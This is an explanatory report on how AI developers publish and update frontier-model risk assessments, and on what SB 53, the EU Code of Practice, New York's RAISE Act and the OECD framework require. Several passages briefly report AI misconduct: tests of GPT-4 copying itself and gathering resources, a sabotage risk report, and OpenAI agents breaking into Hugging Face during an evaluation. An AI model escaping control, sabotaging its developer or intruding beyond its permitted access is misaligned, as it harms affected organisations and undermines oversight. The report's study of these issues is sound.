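# How AI developers report changes in their risk assessments and newly found risks

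## What the reports are and how the practice began

Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of GPT), Google DeepMind and other companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models publish assessments of the severe harm those models could do. The assessments usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that act against their developers' intentions. The developer describes the tests it ran, the results, the protections it has put in place and the risk it thinks remains. Developers began publishing these assessments voluntarily, and California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now cover part of the practice.

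Developers release new models every few months and revise their tests and standards almost as often. A reader who compares this year's assessment with last year's will therefore find differences, but will struggle to tell whether the danger has grown.

### The basic terms, in one example

Take a developer that has just trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

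A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define the term to cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones have appeared.

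"Help someone make a biological weapon" is too vague to test, so the developer needs a *threat model*, which names an actor, a path and an outcome. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to obtain a weapon of a known kind. In the other, a better-resourced team, perhaps including experts, makes something new that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. The choice of threat model matters because an AI model that explains laboratory basics may really help a novice but be of no use to the expert team.

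An *evaluation* is a test with a set of tasks, a way of running the model and a scoring rule. The cheapest kind is a list of biology questions. A more expensive kind is the uplift trial, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running uplift trials with novices, testing how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measuring its accuracy on a public set of biology questions. The score also depends on *elicitation*, which is how hard the testers worked to draw out what the model can do. A model that gets one attempt and no tools will look weaker than the same model with a search engine and ten attempts.

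A score means little until the developer has set a *capability threshold*, the score or ability at which its own policy calls for stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which a model meets if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The date matters because a model's help looks larger against the tools of 2021 than against today's, when the same novice could use a dozen other models.

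If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds *safeguards*. Those Anthropic lists for its more capable models include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, checks on customers who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who has them can run it with no filter.) The *residual risk* is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. Anthropic assesses the model and its safeguards together and expresses the residual risk in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible".

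The rating depends on more than the test results. Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced actors with novel weapons, but it still rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. That is one step higher than its rating for the weapons with which its models might already help. Tests alone also do not settle what a model can do. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is weak evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

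### Three kinds of document

These pieces are spread over three kinds of document.

A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it assesses, where the thresholds lie and what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic describes the logic of its original framework as if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then stricter safeguards must be in place. A framework stays in force until the developer replaces it, which may happen soon. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include provisions for revising them.

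A *system card* describes the tests of one model release, their results and the safeguards at launch. It goes out of date as evidence when any of these changes. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, Google favours model cards and Microsoft issues transparency notes, and that these documents have no common structure.

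A *risk report* covers all of a developer's relevant models at a given date. Anthropic includes models that it runs only inside the company, which might otherwise go undescribed. It considers both the models' abilities and their safeguards, then gives an overall rating for each kind of risk. It plans to issue a new report every three to six months.

In the biological example, the framework sets the threshold, the system card gives the new model's score, and the risk report gives the company's judgement on whether somebody could in practice get a weapon with the help of any of its models. A developer takes the test results in its risk report largely from system cards and the risk categories from its framework, so a change in either affects the report's ratings.

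### From model cards to risk reports

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Mitchell and colleagues circulate their proposal for model cards, which later writers usually date to 2019 |
| April 2022 | OpenAI begins its preview of DALL·E 2, an image generator with a system card |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes GPT-4's system card |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
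| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic publishes a pilot risk report on sabotage |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the first company-wide risk report |

The earliest forerunner of these reports was the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that potential users could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance figures. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the intended card as a document of a page or two. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its nine headings, which run from model details and intended use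 to ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues recognized that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and all the later documents in this line share this weakness.

The system card extended reporting from the model to the product around it, including its filters, usage rules and monitoring. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. OpenAI was already using the name in 2022. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier card for the DALL·E 2 preview, which began in April 2022 according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

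The system card took on something like its present role with the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI (2023) attached to the model's technical report. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from biorisk to law, and arranged for the Alignment Research Center to run a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. OpenAI studied both an early version with minimal safety measures and the version it launched, so readers could see roughly what the safeguards had achieved. It also compared GPT-4 with earlier models, and on its internal tests the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one kind of invented fact. The comparison was looser for the dangers that now dominate these documents. OpenAI described GPT-4's cybersecurity abilities,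 for example, as "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models.

Four months later, seven companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model more powerful than those then on the market. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitment, and the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each report should give the safety evaluations, the significant limits on performance, the effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The list does not include an explanation of how the new results relate to the old ones.

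The safety framework came that September. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund name Anthropic as the first company to publish one and count 11 others that have since adopted something similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the early followers. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 encouraged the practice. Sixteen companies, and four more later, agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to go ahead with a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below them. They also agreed that where a company's approach changes, it "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This promise is useful, but it covers a company's methods and policies and does not require the company to reconcile one model's results with the next.

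Risk reports grew out of Anthropic's framework. The company regards its May 2025 report on safeguards as a first attempt. The next, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for a requirement that the framework would impose only at a higher level of capability. It assessed the risk that the company's own models would contribute to a later catastrophe through actions nobody intended, and found that risk very low but not fully negligible. Two reviews, one internal and one by METR, agreed with that level but doubted some of the argument. The pilot is called a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk without claiming to have reached a level fixed in advance. It was already partly out of date when it came out at the end of October, because it described the summer and dealt mainly with Claude Opus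 4, the most capable model when drafting began, with only limited discussion of later models.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and made the risk report a regular obligation. Part of the reason was that a threshold required a yes or no answer, and for biology the company often could not honestly give either. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. They say Anthropic itself acknowledged this. Having to describe the risk in a report either way weakens that incentive but does not remove it, since the company still chooses the wording and largely grades itself.

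### Five reasons why a result can change

AI developers commonly report changes like those in this invented example. In spring, a developer reports that its best model answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, and it rates the biological risk "very low". In autumn, the developer reports 75 percent for a new model and rates the risk "low".

The new model may know more virology, as most readers will assume, but the developer may also have changed the test. Giving the new model a search tool, allowing it more attempts or dropping faulty questions could each account for some or all of the 15 points. Scores can also fail to show changes in ability. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the evaluation has reached *saturation*, and the score stays about the same however much more the next model can do.

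The threshold may have moved, as it did in February 2026 in the part of Anthropic's framework on the automation of AI research. Williams and Freund explain that the framework previously had two thresholds, the lower of which was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new version has only one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that could do the entry-level job but couldn't speed up progress that much would have been over the lower threshold in January but under the new one in March, with no change in the model or in any test.

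Changes to safeguards can also change the risk rating, and they affect it more than they affect the capability score. The two versions of GPT-4 behaved quite differently although they came from the same base model. A developer that improves its filters can report lower risk from a more capable model. If it loosens them for some customers, it may have to report higher risk even though the model hasn't changed.

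Finally, a developer may discover a fact that was already true when it made its earlier assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers were still not running on that traffic in February 2026, when Anthropic gave its "very low but not negligible" rating. If a developer revises a rating because of such a discovery, the new rating corrects the old one and is not evidence of a trend.

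These causes can act together or cancel out. In the August report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic also raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from those two phrases how much of the change came from more capable models and how much from better information. An unchanged rating is just as hard to interpret. In February, one phrase covered both Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model with lighter protections, and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger one with heavier protections. If two successive reports had covered those models separately, the rating would have stayed the same even though both the model and its safeguards had changed.

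Outsiders can rarely separate the causes of a change in a risk assessment, because they lack the old model, the full test or the details of the safeguards. The developer usually has all three, so it can run the old model through the new test, or compare the new result with the old threshold, and publish the findings.

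## What laws, codes and public commitments require

California's and New York's laws require large developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires a dated changelog for the risk assessment itself, which is much closer to what a reader needs, but the full document goes to a regulator. The reporting framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs for the G7 requires neither a justification nor a changelog. Neither the state laws nor the EU Code puts developers under a general duty to run new tests on old models.

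### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to these companies.

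The act covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer can therefore comply without addressing risks such as mass political manipulation, which the EU Code covers.

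The main public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the section on reporting duties, lists the required contents. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its own framework. It may put all of this in a system card, which the largest companies were already publishing.

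Nothing on the list refers to the previous model, so the invented developer whose virology score rose from 60 to 75 percent could satisfy the act by summarising the autumn assessment alone. It would not have to mention the earlier score of 60 percent, or that it had given the new model a search tool.

The act also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each company sets its own criterion, which the public can read. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they have no published criterion. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

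A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will not learn from them whether the risk has changed.

SB 53 addresses changes in risk assessment most directly through its rules on frameworks. A large developer's framework must cover ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties and the criteria that trigger an update. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of the entry-level-researcher threshold in February 2026 looks like the kind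 of change this rule is meant to cover. But the developer does not have to explain which earlier models would have been assessed differently under the new threshold, and a single paragraph of justification might well be enough.

A large developer must also comply with its framework. If it expects to break the framework's rules, it can still change them first, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons in time.

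A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

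SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, and in its first year it did not cover a large one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to a technical report OpenAI published that August. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in seems to have fallen outside the law because an attack that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show materially greater catastrophic risk.

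The act's ban on false statements is broader than its reporting duties. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 rating would probably be exempt if the company neither knew nor had good reason to know at the time that filters were not running on its contractor traffic. The act does not expressly require a developer to correct a published report after learning that it was wrong, but if Anthropic repeated the old rating after discovering the gap, good faith would be hard to claim.

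Penalties depend on severity and go up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, and only large developers are liable. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under this chapter. Even for the smallest of the large developers, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. The act also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. This protection matters because outsiders may be unable to spot a misleading summary.

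The case for this light approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that early rules may entrench bad policy while delay leaves society exposed. It describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The argument is reasonable, but a law that lets each developer choose its tests and thresholds also lets it change them, which makes risk assessments harder to compare. Government checking is also weak, because the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but the act gives it no power to test a model.

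Much of the detail was still open in November 2026. Singer and colleagues say the choices facing California include which companies the rules should apply to, how detailed a framework should be and how the state should sort incident information. They also want the state to make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. The first official review is due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly reports on incidents and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

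### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers can meet those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers that do not sign the code must comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

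The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they had only 5 to 15 providers in mind. They warn that the Act's threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusts it.

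The central document is the Model Report, which a provider must give to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office agrees that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version immediately. In the report, the provider must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are perhaps the most useful item in the chapter for anyone following risk over time, because the developer commits in advance to what would change its conclusion.

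For each relevant evaluation, the Code requires the provider to describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The provider must also compare scores across test settings and across versions of the model, but the Code uses "versions" to mean variants of one model with, for example, different tools or safeguards. It doesn't require a like-for-like comparison with the provider's other models on the market, including earlier generations. A high-level description of how the new model differs from them is enough.

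The provider must also tell the AI Office about any material change in the wider risk landscape that results from the model. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow. Such information may not change the model's own risk rating, but it helps the regulator see that the usual ways of assessing or containing models may stop working.

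After release, a provider must update the Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider itself listed has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs.
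- Its use, or the way companies build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- Evaluation methods have improved materially, old tests have turned out to be a poor guide to real behaviour, or the assessment seems materially inaccurate for some other reason.

The last ground can apply even when the model has not changed. A developer would have to reopen its assessment if it found that its filters were off, or if a better test revealed an ability the old one missed. SB 53 has no comparable rule for published reports.

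If a provider deliberately changes a model, it must complete a new risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available on the market. If something else prompts the update, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The provider must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one the provider has already shown to be safe. The provider must give the AI Office access to each update within five business days of confirming it internally.

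Each updated Model Report or safety framework must include a changelog describing how and why it changed, with a version number and a date. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that it is failing to follow it. The assessment must list every instance of non-adherence since the last one and give the reasons. The signatory must send the AI Office the unredacted framework and any updates within five business days of confirming them.

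The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and of updates to them, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not list the changelog among the summary's contents. A signatory could therefore arguably give the AI Office a full explanation of why its rating rose from "very low" to "low" and tell the public only that the rating is "low".

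The incident rules are stricter than California's, and their deadlines depend on the type of harm. After learning that its model was involved, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would seem to fall under the five-day rule if it meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

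The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force a week earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. However, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the duties on general-purpose models and the power to fine already apply. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

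The AI Office first used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because he represents model providers and followed the supervision at first hand. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. Arab48 instead reports that the requests about safety and security went to more than 30 companies, so it is uncertain how many developers had to answer questions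 about their risk assessments.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. As Arab48 points out, a request does not in itself establish a breach or impose a penalty. But the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading information, and the AI Office may evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

On 28 October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), guidance that interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist. A provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risk process, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process is adequate. Its framework must describe this allocation. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out who was responsible for a risk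 rating that later proved wrong, and who was supposed to check it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and a much-changed one on 27 March 2026. The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one, so summaries written before the amendment may be out of date.

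New York's final RAISE Act copies much of California's law. It has the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A large developer that properly justifies a changed framework in California should therefore have little extra to write for New York. The New York act also shares a weakness with California's, since a transparency report can omit any comparison with the previous model. The rule on redactions also appears to be the same, judging by Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

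The incident deadline is the largest difference for a reporting team. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Delaying a formal conclusion therefore does not extend the deadline. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours. The new office also receives the confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months.

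New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with its business names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. These requirements don't address model risk, but the list will show which companies accept that the act applies to them.

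The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for later ones. The office can also make rules, including further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could demand better explanations of changed results without passing another law.

More states are following. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an outside audit but is otherwise nearly identical to the other two laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Federal law could still override these state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as a consensus forms around published safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with a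 designated federal standard in place of its own incident rules.

### The OECD framework for the Hiroshima process

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the code's reporting framework. Organisations that choose to take part fill in a public questionnaire with seven sections, from risk identification to "advancing human and global interests". It covers much more than catastrophic risk, including privacy, copyright, watermarking and digital literacy.

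A few of the questions cover how the organisation handles change, including how often it updates its public reports on its AI systems, how it reflects significant new releases in them, and when and under what circumstances it updates its risk policies. But no question covers what has changed since the organisation's last submission, so a company could answer every question fully and still leave a reader unable to tell whether its models had become more dangerous.

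In practice, the answers can be less detailed than that. In its submission of 22 April 2025, Anthropic (2025) refers the reader at least partly to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages, in 36 of its 39 answers, and often the answer contains nothing else. When asked how often it updates its reports, the company gives no interval and points to the hub and its link to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card. It does say that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each new release. For the circumstances in which it revises its policies, it refers the reader to the hub's section on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

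Linking to existing pages is a poor method for a periodic report, although it saves work and spares the company from keeping two versions of the same text. The submission is dated, but the linked pages can change at any time without any sign of it in the questionnaire. A reader who opens the links a year later sees the current text and cannot reconstruct what the company was telling people in April 2025. Quoting the relevant passages or linking to dated copies would have avoided the problem with little extra work.

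### The duties side by side

The EU column describes what signatories of the Code commit to do. The fines in that column come from the AI Act, which binds providers whether or not they have signed the Code.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | New York RAISE Act | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force since January 2026 | Voluntary route to meeting the AI Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
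| Who | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Same thresholds as California | Organisations that choose to take part |
| What the public gets | Framework; transparency report | Summaries of framework and Model Report, where necessary for assessing or reducing risk | Framework; transparency report | The completed questionnaire |
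| What the authorities get | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; ownership disclosure | No separate report |
| When a model report is due | At or before deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By market release; after material changes; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | At or before deployment, as in California | Not tied to a model release |
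| Other regular duties | Framework review every year; internal-use summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Framework assessment every 12 months | Framework review every year; internal-use summary every three months; disclosure statement every two years | Submission for a stated reporting period |
| What the developer must explain about changes | Justification for a material change to the framework, within 30 days | Changelog for framework and Model Report, with reasons, version and date; the AI Office gets updates within five business days | Justification for a material change to the framework, as in California | General questions about how it updates reports and policies |
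| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

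## Deciding when a report or an update is due

Beyond the deadlines in the state laws and the EU Code, a developer has to decide for itself when to report. It can report at every release, at a fixed interval, when it starts to use a model internally, or after a jump in capability, a change in safeguards, or an incident.

### What each trigger catches

Reporting at every release is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can see that a model has come out and look for the report. But developers release many minor variants, and a team that has to write a full assessment of each one will probably copy most of it from the last. The rule also doesn't cover models that stay inside the company or changes made after launch.

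A capability trigger focuses reporting on the models most likely to have added danger. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But applying the trigger requires a decision about what "clearly" means and tests that still register gains. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's admission in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains.

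When reports are due at fixed intervals, a developer can't avoid one by concluding that nothing important has happened. But a fixed interval doesn't adjust to the pace of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a METR analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-monthly report now has to cover about as much progress as a yearly one did then.

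Outsiders usually can't see when safeguards change, which is a good reason to make such changes a trigger for a report or an update. But a developer can report only changes it knows about, so this trigger would not have helped while Anthropic was unaware that its classifiers were not running on contractor traffic.

An incident provides real-world evidence, often of something the tests missed. But it comes late, and whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition, as the Hugging Face break-in showed in California.

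The start of internal use is the earliest of the six triggers. It is also the only one designed for models that might sabotage their developer's work or speed up its research before the public has heard of them. The objection to this trigger is that it could require too many reports. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Reporting on each would take a lot of work and would show competitors what the company was trying.

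A sensible policy therefore requires reports at fixed intervals and whenever one of several specified events occurs. Developers can then report urgent news early, and use the scheduled reports to cover anything that nobody recognised as a triggering event.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Three releases in 2025 show how much can depend on the definition of a trigger, even for the simple rule of reporting at release.

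Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote a governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager".

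Google called it "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments. According to its model card, Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with no interval stated. The detailed report came out in late June, according to Fortune (2025). When British lawmakers accused the company that August of a breach of trust over publication, Google replied about testing, saying that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

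A preview may still change, which is some reason to wait for the final version. But people outside Google were already using the preview, and Google described it in its own card as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Google was quicker with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists that model's card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, so the card was published no later than the launch.

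OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This explanation has some merit, because the White House commitment covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and two days later OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a system card. In May, OpenAI put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, and in August it published a system card for GPT-5 on the day of launch.

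xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not have used the same explanation for Grok 4, which it presented on 9 July 2025 as the most intelligent model in the world. It published no system card at launch. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the results appeared only in a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. Grok 4.1 came out that November with a model card dated the same day.

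Google's explanation depended on what counts as a release, and OpenAI's on what counts as a frontier model. A developer can settle both questions in advance by stating in its framework which models are exempt and that the report is due on the first day people outside the company can use the model for ordinary work. Under SB 53, a public preview would probably count as deployment anyway.

### Three months or six

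Under the first version of its framework, Anthropic had to repeat its comprehensive evaluations every three months. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months. The interval applied to testing, not publication, but a report can't be more current than the tests behind it.

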